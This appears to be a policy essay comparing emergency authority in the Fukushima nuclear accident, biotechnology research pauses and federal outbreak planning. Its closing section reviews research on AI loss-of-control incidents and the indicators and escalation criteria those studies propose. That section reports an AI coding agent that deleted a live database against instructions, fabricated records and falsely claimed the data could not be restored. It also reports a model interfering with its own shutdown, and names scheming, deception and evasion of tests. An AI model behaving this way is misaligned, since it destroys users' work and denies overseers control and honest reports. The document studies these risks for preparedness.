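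The seawater dispute, the best-known example of interference from Tokyo, changed nothing at the reactor because the pumping never stopped. Most of the other advice from the prime minister's office also made little difference because Yoshida had usually already reached the same conclusion. But the Cabinet committee found that TEPCO gave way in several cases where the two disagreed, including over how to lower the pressure and inject water at Unit 2 and over the use of fresh water at Unit 3. Those cases are better evidence for the charge of interference because the advice affected what workers did.

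### The joint headquarters

By the evening of March 14, Unit 2 was also losing its cooling water, and its fuel was being damaged. During the night, TEPCO's president, Masataka Shimizu, called senior politicians about pulling staff out. Kan took this to mean that the company would abandon the plant, so he summoned Shimizu and refused to allow it. At about 5:30 a.m. on March 15, Kan went to TEPCO's head office and set up a joint government-company headquarters there. Soon after 6:00, the Unit 4 building exploded and the pressure in part of Unit 2's containment fell sharply.

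The joint headquarters had no basis in the emergency law, and the Diet commission called the decision to create it "unfathomable". The Cabinet committee was less critical, because the government got much better information once its officials were in the same building as TEPCO's. The committee still advised against repeating the arrangement, because other power companies have their head offices far from Tokyo and officials should be able to get the information they need without working from the operator's offices.

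### Evacuation

The off-site center was supposed to draft the evacuation orders. When neither it nor NISA produced any in time, the prime minister's office made the decisions. The table combines times from the Diet commission and Endo's chronology in *Participation in the Independent Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Accident*.

| Time | Order | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
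| March 11, about 8:50 p.m. | Evacuate within 2 km | Fukushima Prefecture |
| March 11, 9:23 p.m. | Evacuate within 3 km, stay indoors within 10 km | National government |
| March 12, 5:44 a.m. | Evacuate within 10 km | National government |
| March 12, 6:25 p.m. | Evacuate within 20 km | National government |
| March 15, 11:00 a.m. | Stay indoors from 20 to 30 km | National government |

The prefecture acted alone because it did not know what the national government was doing. When the 3 km evacuation order came, only a fifth of residents in the plant's town knew about the accident. Many left with almost nothing, expecting to return within days, and had to move again each time the zone grew. Some went to places with more radiation than those they had left. About 146,500 people left under government orders. Sixty patients from hospitals and nursing homes in the 20 km zone died in March from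 complications related to the evacuation.

On March 16, US time, the American government advised its citizens within 50 miles (about 80 km) of the plant to leave. Japan had told residents within about 20 km to leave. At home, the United States plans evacuations only out to 10 miles (about 16 km).

The investigators disagreed about whether Japan could have drawn better evacuation zones. The government had spent about 12 billion yen on SPEEDI, a computer system for predicting where radiation would spread, but did not use its forecasts to plan the evacuation. The Diet commission thought the forecasts would have been too unreliable without data on how much radiation was escaping. The Cabinet committee and the Kitazawa commission thought that forecasts from wind and weather alone would have helped. Circular zones don't take the wind into account, so even a rough forecast was probably worth having.

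### What the investigators relied on

All of the investigators faced distrust. Kan's government appointed the Cabinet committee, which interviewed 772 people but could not compel anyone to cooperate. Opposition parties did not trust the committee and pushed for the Diet commission, which interviewed 1,167 people and could have parliament demand documents, a power it needed to get records from NISA. The Kitazawa commission interviewed more than 300 people, including Kan for about three hours, but TEPCO's management refused to take part. For events inside the plant, it relied largely on the Cabinet committee's interim report. TEPCO's investigators were eight of its own employees, who interviewed about 600 others.

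These differences matter most for the alleged withdrawal. The Diet commission concluded that Kan probably had not prevented a full withdrawal. Managers at the plant had never considered abandoning it, the head office had no record of such a decision, and the evacuation plan kept an emergency crew on site. NISA's director-general said that Shimizu had not asked about a full withdrawal, and staff at the off-site center, who were on the video link, said that nobody had discussed one. TEPCO also denied planning one. The Cabinet committee could not settle the question. The Kitazawa commission doubted TEPCO's version because it was so unusual for a company president to call politicians in the middle of the night.

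The Diet commission has much better evidence about what TEPCO intended. But Kan had to act on what Shimizu said, and the commission itself blamed Shimizu for not stating the company's intentions clearly. Kan may have been right to demand that a crew remain, even if he was wrong about the plan. The more serious criticism is that the prime minister's office did not ask Shimizu what he meant, or prepare to protect residents in case everyone did have to leave the plant.

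The Diet commission concluded that intervention from the prime minister's office helped make the accident worse. The Kitazawa commission credited Kan with refusing the withdrawal and creating the joint headquarters, which it thought had a "certain effect" on the response. Otherwise it was nearly as critical as the Diet commission, finding that the interventions almost always achieved nothing or added confusion and stress. Endo, one of its members, complained of "micromanagement from the very top". Both commissions also called the disaster man-made and blamed much of it on the failure of TEPCO and the regulators to prepare.

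TEPCO's staff also made serious mistakes. At Unit 3, they turned off an emergency cooling system before they had another way to inject water, and the reactor went without water for more than six hours. The Cabinet committee contrasted this with Fukushima Daini, a nearby TEPCO plant where the staff generally tested the alternative before switching. Daini still had outside power, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but the committee judged Daiichi's response inappropriate even so. Somebody with technical knowledge needed to be checking the operator's work, because keeping politicians out of the control room would not have fixed this.

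### The line between technical and political authority

The Diet commission wanted the operator to take responsibility for the reactors, and the national and local governments to deal with radiation outside the site. The Cabinet committee wanted the operator to act first and the government to step in only if the operator's response was inadequate. *National and Local Government Activities and Proposal to the Future* (Nitta, 2014) describes a government overhaul that also separated on-site from off-site work. Homma, writing for the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, accepts this division but warns that each side may sometimes have to act in the other's area.

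In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) replaced NISA. According to Lukner and Sakaki, the NRA is independent by law, does not belong to a ministry that promotes nuclear power, and has five commissioners whose appointments the Diet must approve. Under the revised emergency law, as translated by Japanese Law Translation, the NRA reports an emergency to the prime minister and drafts the declaration, which METI's minister used to do. The prime minister still issues the declaration and leads the headquarters, with the NRA's chair as one of the deputies.

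The prime minister can still give instructions to the operator, but these can no longer cover matters that depend on the NRA's technical judgment about plant safety. If the seawater question came up again, the prime minister could order evacuations, ask for military help and tell the company to cooperate, but could not overrule the NRA on whether seawater was safe. This exception remains in the latest version of the *Act on Special Measures for Responding to Nuclear Disasters* (1999) listed on Japanese Law Translation, which includes amendments up to 2021. Local governments within about 30 km of a plant now prepare nuclear emergency plans, according to the Cabinet Office's *Enhancing and Strengthening Local Nuclear Emergency Preparedness Systems*.

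The new rule would not have stopped Takekuro's telephone call, which was not a legal instruction. It also protects the regulator's judgment, not the site superintendent's, so it depends on a regulator that can answer the question. In 2011 the government's own nuclear experts could not, which was one reason Kan stopped relying on them. The prime minister's office may not have improved as much as the law. According to the foreword to International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), a follow-up to the Kitazawa investigation, the COVID-19 response again revealed the lack of an effective command structure in that office.

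## Biotechnology: research pauses and the federal plan for biological emergencies

A nuclear reactor needs a license to run, which gives the government a way to stop it, but biologists in the early 1970s needed no license to move genes between species. When some of them decided that certain experiments might be dangerous, no agency had clear power to order a halt, so they asked each other to stop.

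### The 1974 letter

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. By 1974 they could put such a piece into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium, and have the bacterium copy it. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so nobody could say where the new DNA might end up. Scientists at a 1973 conference had asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the problem.

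The academy's committee, chaired by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, answered with a letter in the journal *Science*. The letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They admitted they were acting on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile work might never happen.

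The eleven signers had no authority to enforce the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes it as "universally observed", despite protests from many scientists. It probably helped that few laboratories could do the experiments, several signers ran such laboratories, and everyone expected the pause to be short.

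### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The international meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. About 150 scientists attended, along with some lawyers and journalists. They agreed to end the pause for most experiments. In place of the pause, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle of matching containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, and it described four levels of containment.

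| Level | Intended for | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates aerosols |
| Moderate | Experiments that could produce a significantly harmful organism | Air pressure kept below that outside, gloves, weakened bacteria |
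| High | Experiments that could create a serious danger to staff or the public | Air locks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste |

The weakened bacteria were the most original part of the scheme. Participants realized they could breed strains barely able to survive outside a laboratory, which might make the experiments safer by "many orders of magnitude". Some experiments still had to wait, including those that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens or genes for toxins. The statement recommended starting with strict standards and revising them as scientists learned more about the risks. Like the 1974 letter, it was not legally binding.

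NIH turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines over the next sixteen months. According to NIH (1976), the guidelines were stricter than the Asilomar statement and took effect on June 23, 1976, for the agency's own laboratories and everyone it funded. They defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and separate levels for the weakened organisms. NIH expected other laboratories to adopt the guidelines but could not require them to. An interagency committee then persuaded other federal agencies to require the same of the researchers they funded (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The guidelines never became law, so a company that paid for its own experiments could legally ignore them.

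NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages from the late 1970s, as laboratories gained experience without a known case of illness caused by recombinant DNA. The Asilomar conference had recommended this procedure, and it worked because NIH could revise its own rules without new legislation.

### Cambridge, Massachusetts

In 1976 Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in an old biology building. *Send in the Clones* (1978), an article in the Harvard student newspaper, described the building as run-down and infested with insects. The Cambridge City Council held its first hearing on June 23, the day NIH released its guidelines. Two weeks later, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council relied on Harvard and MIT to comply, and they did.

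The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes a seven-month ban on all recombinant DNA research, while a later Crimson article, *Testing 'God's Law'*, puts it at six months. Seven months fits the other records better. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually* reports that in January 1977 the council rejected extending the ban by another 90 days and settled on 30. The council passed a permanent ordinance on February 7.

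The council had also asked for a citizen board to review the research. City manager James Sullivan explained how he chose its members in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral residents because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the scientists disagreed and it would be hard to find any who had not already taken a side. He noted residents' concern that the people controlling the experiments would be scientists with an interest in them. The members he chose included a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor and an infectious disease doctor. The board could hire consultants and request laboratory plans from the universities, but it could only give advice.

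The board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions, and the council agreed 9–0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required laboratories to test their organisms for antibiotic resistance and to try to monitor whether the organisms survived in workers' bodies. It required weakened organisms for all P3 work and banned more hazardous work. Unlike the federal guidelines, it applied to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. The health commissioner could close a laboratory that broke the rules, and the ordinance did not require a court order first. Violators also faced a fine of $200 a day.

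Relaxing the local rules was harder. Even if NIH lowered the containment it had required for an experiment in June 1976, a Cambridge laboratory still needed approval from a new city biohazards committee. By October 1978, when Harvard's $600,000 laboratory was about to open with the committee's approval, the national rules had become looser than the city's. Harvard wanted Congress to put the standards under federal control, but Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research.

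Cambridge had more direct power over its laboratories than Suffolk County had over Shoreham, because the laboratories needed no federal license. But the closest vote in Cambridge was on a moratorium that the universities could have refused to obey, and the council gained the power to close a laboratory only after the most heated part of the argument.

### Who defined the risk at Asilomar

Scholars still argue about whether Asilomar was a good model. Critics such as the historian Susan Wright and the policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge board, complained that the scientists had narrowed a large question to accidental escapes, which molecular biologists could hope to prevent with better laboratories and weaker bacteria. The meeting left out biological weapons and the genetic modification of people, and the public had no vote on whether the work should go ahead. The participants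 wanted to get back to their experiments, so they had an obvious interest in focusing on a problem they could solve themselves.

Berg later replied that the organizers had left out the broader questions on purpose. Changing human genes was a distant prospect in 1975, while laboratories were ready to start the postponed experiments and needed safety rules within months. Few people outside the field knew enough to say which containment level each experiment needed.

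On safety, the reply is fairly convincing. Cambridge asked residents with no stake in the research, and they reached much the same answer as the scientists, with extra monitoring. But they took several months, and their instructions limited them to public health in the city, so their report is not evidence that the broader questions could wait. The worst omission from Asilomar's agenda was weapons. In the same years, the Soviet Union was building a secret program that later engineered antibiotic-resistant bacteria for war, which was close to the first type of experiment in the 1974 letter. A longer agenda would probably not have stopped the Soviet program, but containment levels offered no protection against people who intended to release an organism.

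Scientists' expertise is also a better reason to let them set containment levels than to let them decide what counts as a risk. A structural engineer can't judge whether a strain of *E. coli* will survive in a drain, but can reasonably ask who benefits from the experiment and who would live next to the laboratory.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Researchers often do it to learn which natural strains could cause a pandemic. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu able to spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to a voluntary pause, much like the one Berg's committee agreed to in 1974, and they ended it a year later.

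In 2014, federal laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. After these accidents, the White House stopped new funding that October for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with existing grants or private money to pause voluntarily. NIH identified 21 affected projects and later allowed 10 to continue. The funding pause ended in December 2017, when NIH added an extra review before funding such work, according to The Verge's *Risky mutant virus research can once again receive government funding* (2017).

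A panel at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) carried out that review, but only for projects that funding agencies referred to it. Agencies had to refer any project "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found that HHS had not given the agencies a standard for interpreting that phrase. The panel had reviewed very few projects by then, and without a clear standard nobody could tell whether dangerous proposals were rare or agencies did not recognize them.

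A stricter policy in 2024 combined the review with older rules on research that someone could misuse. Universities prepared for it to start on May 6, 2025. On May 5, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) called for immediately suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready. In June, according to a notice the University of Maine forwarded to its researchers, NIH ended its support for such projects in China and other countries whose oversight it considered inadequate, and suspended the rest. Because the order relied on the terms of the grants, officials did not need an emergency declaration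 or a court order. The order also disclaims any intent to create rights that a researcher could enforce in court.

The replacement arrived more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, turned the suspension into a ban on federal funding. It covers research that could seriously harm society and that aims at, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving one of seven outcomes. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses.

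Research that only might produce one of these outcomes can still get federal money, but a new independent body must first review it and recommend whether to fund it, and the funding agency then decides. Scientists must assess their own proposals before anyone else does. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet the definition of banned research, they must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A laboratory that fails to recognize and report such an experiment can lose its grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

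A virologist deciding whether a risk is "substantial" has no instrument reading to go by, unlike a shift manager at a nuclear plant. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, worried that the policy could be too loose or too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expected the policy to discourage infectious disease research in general. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. This makes it more likely that the definition covers work that could not start a pandemic.

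The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) also objected. Allen Segal, its strategy chief, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. This is a reasonable alternative for experiments with moderate risks, but it's less persuasive for the most dangerous ones, since the 2014 accidents happened in well-funded federal laboratories with trained staff.

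The NIH notice on the policy kept the affected projects on hold until agencies had issued detailed guidance and set up the review body. The government's deadline for creating the body was October 18, 2026, and it set two different deadlines for the guidance, one in November 2026 and one in January 2027. Scientists whose projects NIH paused in mid-2025 have waited well over a year, longer than either the pause that followed the 1974 letter or the Cambridge moratorium. An agency can ask for a faster review, within 30 days, if officials declare a public health or agricultural emergency or if the work is critical to national security. An emergency declaration can therefore make it easier to start risky research, whereas in most of the nuclear cases it was a reason to restrict something.

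### When the money is private

A funder can act quickly because it can stop funding an experiment without proving that the experiment is dangerous. But withholding money does not stop a company that never applied for a grant, and according to a footnote in the July 2026 policy, only a new statute would allow the government to stop all such research in the United States.

Trump's 2025 order gave officials 180 days to produce a strategy for privately funded research and to propose legislation to fill any gaps in authority. More than eight months after that deadline, the new policy still left the subject for a working group to "explore".

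Federal officials have tried to extend the funding power by attaching conditions to the whole institution instead of the individual grant. A university that receives federal life sciences money must now report its privately funded gain-of-function work every year. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft published in August to replace guidelines dating from 1976, would go further and apply biosafety rules to all biohazard research at any institution with NIH funding. Since universities depend heavily on that money, the rules would probably cover most academic laboratories.

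The policy does not bind a start-up funded entirely by investors. If the company wanted to make a flu virus more transmissible, the policy would only encourage it to review the risks and warn that failing to do so might affect future applications for federal money. Other laws might still apply, such as the regulations on "select agents", a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. These regulations bind private laboratories too, but a list can miss a new organism or one that was harmless before someone altered it. The Cambridge ordinance had no such gap for recombinant DNA, but it applied only within the city.

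The same problem affects companies that sell made-to-order DNA. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that the government has designed a workable system for screening orders in federally funded science, but Congress would have to extend it to other buyers. Without such a law, a strict funding ban could push some risky work into private or foreign laboratories, where federal officials would know less about it.

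### Who leads when an outbreak begins

Withdrawing a grant does little good once a pathogen is spreading. The federal plan for that situation was the Biological Incident Annex, a 2017 supplement to the government's general disaster plans that covered natural outbreaks as well as accidents and attacks. Under the annex, HHS would lead the public health and medical response. FEMA would coordinate other federal support, especially after a Stafford Act declaration, and the FBI would lead the criminal investigation if someone had released the pathogen deliberately. Like other plans of this kind, the annex assigned roles under existing laws and created no new powers.

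HHS led the early response to COVID-19, and on March 13, 2020, the government's pandemic plan still named it as the lead agency. Six days later, the White House coronavirus task force put FEMA in charge of federal operations. HHS kept its public health and medical role, and senior officials from both agencies worked in a joint command group.

There was a good case for the change, because states were competing for masks and ventilators, and FEMA had regional offices, a large disaster fund and long experience of moving supplies. But FEMA had never led the response to a nationwide epidemic, and its staff had to take over during the crisis from HHS, which had been working on the problem since January. The planners had expected FEMA to help HHS. State officials who had prepared for that arrangement had to find out whom to ask for supplies while their hospitals were running short.

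GAO found confusion about responsibilities both before and after FEMA took over as lead agency. In an April 2021 report on the Americans evacuated from China at the start of the pandemic, it found that agencies within HHS had not agreed which of them was in charge when the first flight landed in California. Staff used protective equipment inconsistently, which put them, the evacuees and nearby communities at risk. HHS had not included such evacuations in its pandemic exercises. This happened weeks before FEMA took over, so the change cannot explain all of the confusion.

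By September 2020, responsibility for medical supplies was moving back from FEMA to HHS, and GAO urged the two agencies to put in writing who would do what. HHS and the Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent department, disagreed with the recommendation and pointed to the work they had already done on supplies. In January 2022, GAO added HHS's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk government programs, citing failures going back more than a decade, including unclear roles.

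## How research proposals define an AI emergency

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research institute RAND Europe, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. The report found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should set off an emergency response. A shift manager at a nuclear plant can declare an emergency by comparing an instrument reading with a written action level, but AI developers and governments have no equivalent.

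The proposals describe several gaps besides the missing threshold. Researchers do not agree on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs matter most. Developers do most of the testing and monitoring themselves, with few outside checks, and a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Models that anyone can download are even harder to monitor, because people can modify and run them without the developer's knowledge. The companies' published safety frameworks also differ on when a problem should go to someone more senior. Ordinary cybersecurity tools are necessary for containment but may not be enough, and any containment measure may fail if an AI system has gained control of significant resources before anyone notices.

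Somani and colleagues want governments and developers to agree on a definition of an AI emergency and on criteria for detecting one. They also want governments to consider mandatory reporting and to protect employees who raise concerns. The definition has to come first, because a company can't report an event or practice for it without knowing what counts as an emergency.

### How much control has to be lost

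Two carefully negotiated definitions of losing control of an AI can classify the same incident differently. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, shows this with a 2025 case in which an AI coding agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to change anything. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The deletion arguably counts under this definition because the agent ignored a direct instruction. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". People regained control easily after the deletion, so it does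 not meet this second definition.

Both definitions are awkward as emergency triggers. Software fails to follow instructions every day, and a government that treated each failure as a loss of control would soon start ignoring them. But if officials have to wait until nobody can see a way to regain control, they will declare an emergency when they can do least about it.

Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They wanted to rate each scenario on severity (how many people it harms and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm). A "deviation" does some harm but costs less than about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control costs more and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent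 and as severe as possible, as in human extinction.

The $1.4 billion line comes from a 2011 US government assessment of threats to the country, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues adjusted this for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and attacks on physical infrastructure, so a different choice from the same document would have put the line about ten times lower. They convert dollars into a score out of 100 with a logarithmic formula:

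score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale, $550 trillion, stands for human extinction. The $1.4 billion threshold scores 62, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about 7 points.

The scheme's second rating adds no information, which is a more serious problem than the choice of line. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both ratings because the scenarios said little about persistence. An AI system that nobody could stop but that had not yet done any damage would score close to zero on current losses, even though early action would help most in that case. The categories are useful for their intended purpose of discussing how bad an outcome would be, but officials couldn't use them to decide when to act.

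By 2026 the International AI Safety Report had changed its definition of loss of control to require that control be "either extremely costly or impossible" to regain. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a taxonomy on this distinction. If regaining control is extremely costly, governments need a plan to contain the system, remove the threat before relaxing containment, and then recover. If it is impossible, a response plan is useless, and the only remedy is to have made society more resilient beforehand, so that regaining control would have been costly but possible.

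Gruetzemacher then divides the costly cases by cause. In an accidental loss of control, nothing resists the people trying to stop it. For example, many AI systems might interact too fast for anyone to supervise them. These cases call for circuit-breakers, automatic interruptions that people can quickly reset, like the trading halts on a stock exchange. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system resists the response and adapts to it, so officials need increasingly severe measures that they authorize deliberately and keep in place until they verify that the threat is gone. The measures for either kind range from ones that affect a single system to shutting down infrastructure that the public also depends on, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges would itself do enormous harm.

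The costly/impossible distinction helps planners decide where to spend money in advance. Backup supplies of food, medicine and electricity would limit the damage from a shutdown, which should also make officials more willing to order one. The distinction is much less helpful during an incident, because people may have to try to regain control and fail before they learn that it was impossible. They also may not know at first whether the system is resisting them. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework and argues that a response should still work when both are poor. This is reasonable for a circuit-breaker that resets in minutes, but hard to accept for a measure that cuts off a region's power, because a false alarm could kill people.

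### Reporting before anyone is hurt

A government could instead require companies to report early signs of trouble, well before anyone loses control of an AI system. Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that a developer write a "national security case" before it releases a frontier model. This is a structured argument that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat, made up of specific claims, each backed by evidence. An incident is any event that weakens one of those claims. The developer would have to notify a government agency immediately, and at most 24 hours after discovering the incident.

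Suppose a developer has claimed that its model can't meaningfully help someone without cybersecurity training to attack critical infrastructure, but then discovers the model coaching an attacker who is targeting an electricity substation. The claim is now false, so the developer has to report the event even if no power has been lost. The agency would coordinate any emergency containment and investigate the cause, and could afterwards require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

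Ortega borrows the approach from industries that already report near misses. In 2024, for example, a nuclear utility notified the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because a secondary containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down. Ortega contrasts this with a definition from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. A developer's staff may not know whether an attack on a water treatment plant could plausibly become a national emergency, especially if nobody on duty understands water systems. They can more easily check whether the attack contradicts something the company has written down.

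The proposal gives developers a reason to claim as little as possible, as Ortega concedes in a footnote. Ortega suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But this brings back much of the vagueness Ortega objects to in the OECD's wording, because deciding whether an event weakens a broad claim takes the same kind of judgment. Ortega also leaves open how strong the evidence must be and how actively developers must look for incidents. Since the 24 hours start at discovery, a company that monitors its models less will have less to report. The regime covers only publicly released models, though Ortega notes it could be extended to models a company uses internally.

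The specific claims are still an advance, because the company does some of the thinking before the emergency, as nuclear plant engineers do when they calculate an action level. The deleted database would count as an incident under this regime only if the developer had made a relevant claim, for instance that its agent obeys an instruction to stop.

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, take a method from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts drew up lists of things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops, and then looked for evidence of them. The items on the list are "indicators", and evidence that one of them is happening is an "indication". Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, the three propose seven indicators of a loss of control:

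- scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers did not intend
- deceiving people
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable users
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training
- drifting away from safe behavior over time

They report that researchers or users have already observed all seven. In one set of experiments by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model interfered with its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions made this less common, but some models still interfered.

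The indicators are used to set a warning level from 0 to 5. At level 1, they appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, and level 3 covers consistent patterns or two or more indicators in the same system. The criteria listed for level 4 are widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control has broken down and corrective measures do not work.

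The scale is hard to apply to the case of the deleted database. After deleting it, the agent created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said that the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preservation and scheming in this behavior. The incident belongs at level 2 because it was isolated, but at level 3 because of the number of indicators, and it meets every condition listed for level 4 except being widespread. The scale doesn't make clear whether a case has to meet all of a level's conditions or only some. Its creators decline to say which level the world had reached when they wrote.

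They also warn that a loss of control could happen in ways nobody has listed, that systems may be in wide use by level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond. Nobody knows how often each indicator gives a false warning, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check the list against.

### Ten real incidents

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) asked when an incident needs an international response, a narrower question than whether it is an emergency for one country. They chose eight criteria from 27 candidates, which came from AI laws and from fields such as finance, public health and nuclear safety, and arranged the eight in a flowchart. They tested their definition on past events.

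The first two questions are whether AI helped cause the incident and whether the incident is in scope. The third is whether one of three events has occurred: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the uncontained theft of a dangerous model's weights, or a developer's inability to confirm that it can correct or shut down its system. Any of these should bring immediate escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. The fourth is whether the incident is part of a pattern, in which case the assessor adds up the harm from the related incidents. The fifth is whether the harm reaches level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale. The sixth and seventh concern harm that spreads across borders and irreversible harm with consequences abroad. The last is whether the incident was a near miss, which leads to an alert instead of full escalation.

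The researchers worked through ten incidents, then varied the facts to see what would change the result. The table follows the paths in their appendix.

| Incident | Result | Deciding question |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers use Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure | Escalate | Severity |
| Users of xAI's Grok create sexualized fake images of real people | Escalate | Cross-border spread |
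| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, leaves its database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users suffer psychological harm | Escalate | Cross-border spread |
| An AI agent publicly attacks a programmer who rejected its code | Alert | Near miss |
| Indian police stop an alleged ricin plot | Discard | AI's role |
| The Israeli military reportedly uses AI to select targets | Discard | Scope |
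| A user whose chats OpenAI had flagged commits a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI's role |
| Russian military intelligence runs an AI-assisted influence campaign | Escalate | Severity |
| A Russian-linked network seeds AI training data with propaganda | Escalate | Severity |

Five of the eight criteria were decisive in at least one case. The question about patterns was never decisive by itself, but it helped to group related events in four of the five cases that escalated. The question about irreversible harm only supported decisions made on other grounds. None of the ten incidents set off the immediate triggers, the part of the framework most like an emergency alarm. Only a variation on the ricin case, in which AI had definitely helped to make the poison, set them off.

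The severity scale worked badly for psychological harm and fake images. Its upper levels depend on countable outcomes, such as deaths and financial losses, and it makes no adjustment when the victims are children. According to the main text, neither case reached level 4, and both escalated only because the harm crossed borders. But the appendix rates the psychological harm at level 4, and another passage in the main text says the severity question caught the fake images. If the people who wrote the criteria had trouble applying them consistently, a duty officer with an hour to decide would probably do worse.

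Chatbot harm raised another difficulty because it is continuous and worldwide. OpenAI had estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Harm like this always meets a test for cross-border spread, so an alarm based on that test would be useless because it would never stop. Gomez and colleagues suggest setting a normal range and escalating when harm rises above it, as banks do with fraud losses. But companies do not yet measure these harms in comparable ways, so nobody knows the normal range.

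The researchers discarded the targeting systems, probably the most severe of the ten cases, because military uses were out of scope, even though their own second criterion does not exclude any field. They propose at least referring such cases to another body and recording them.

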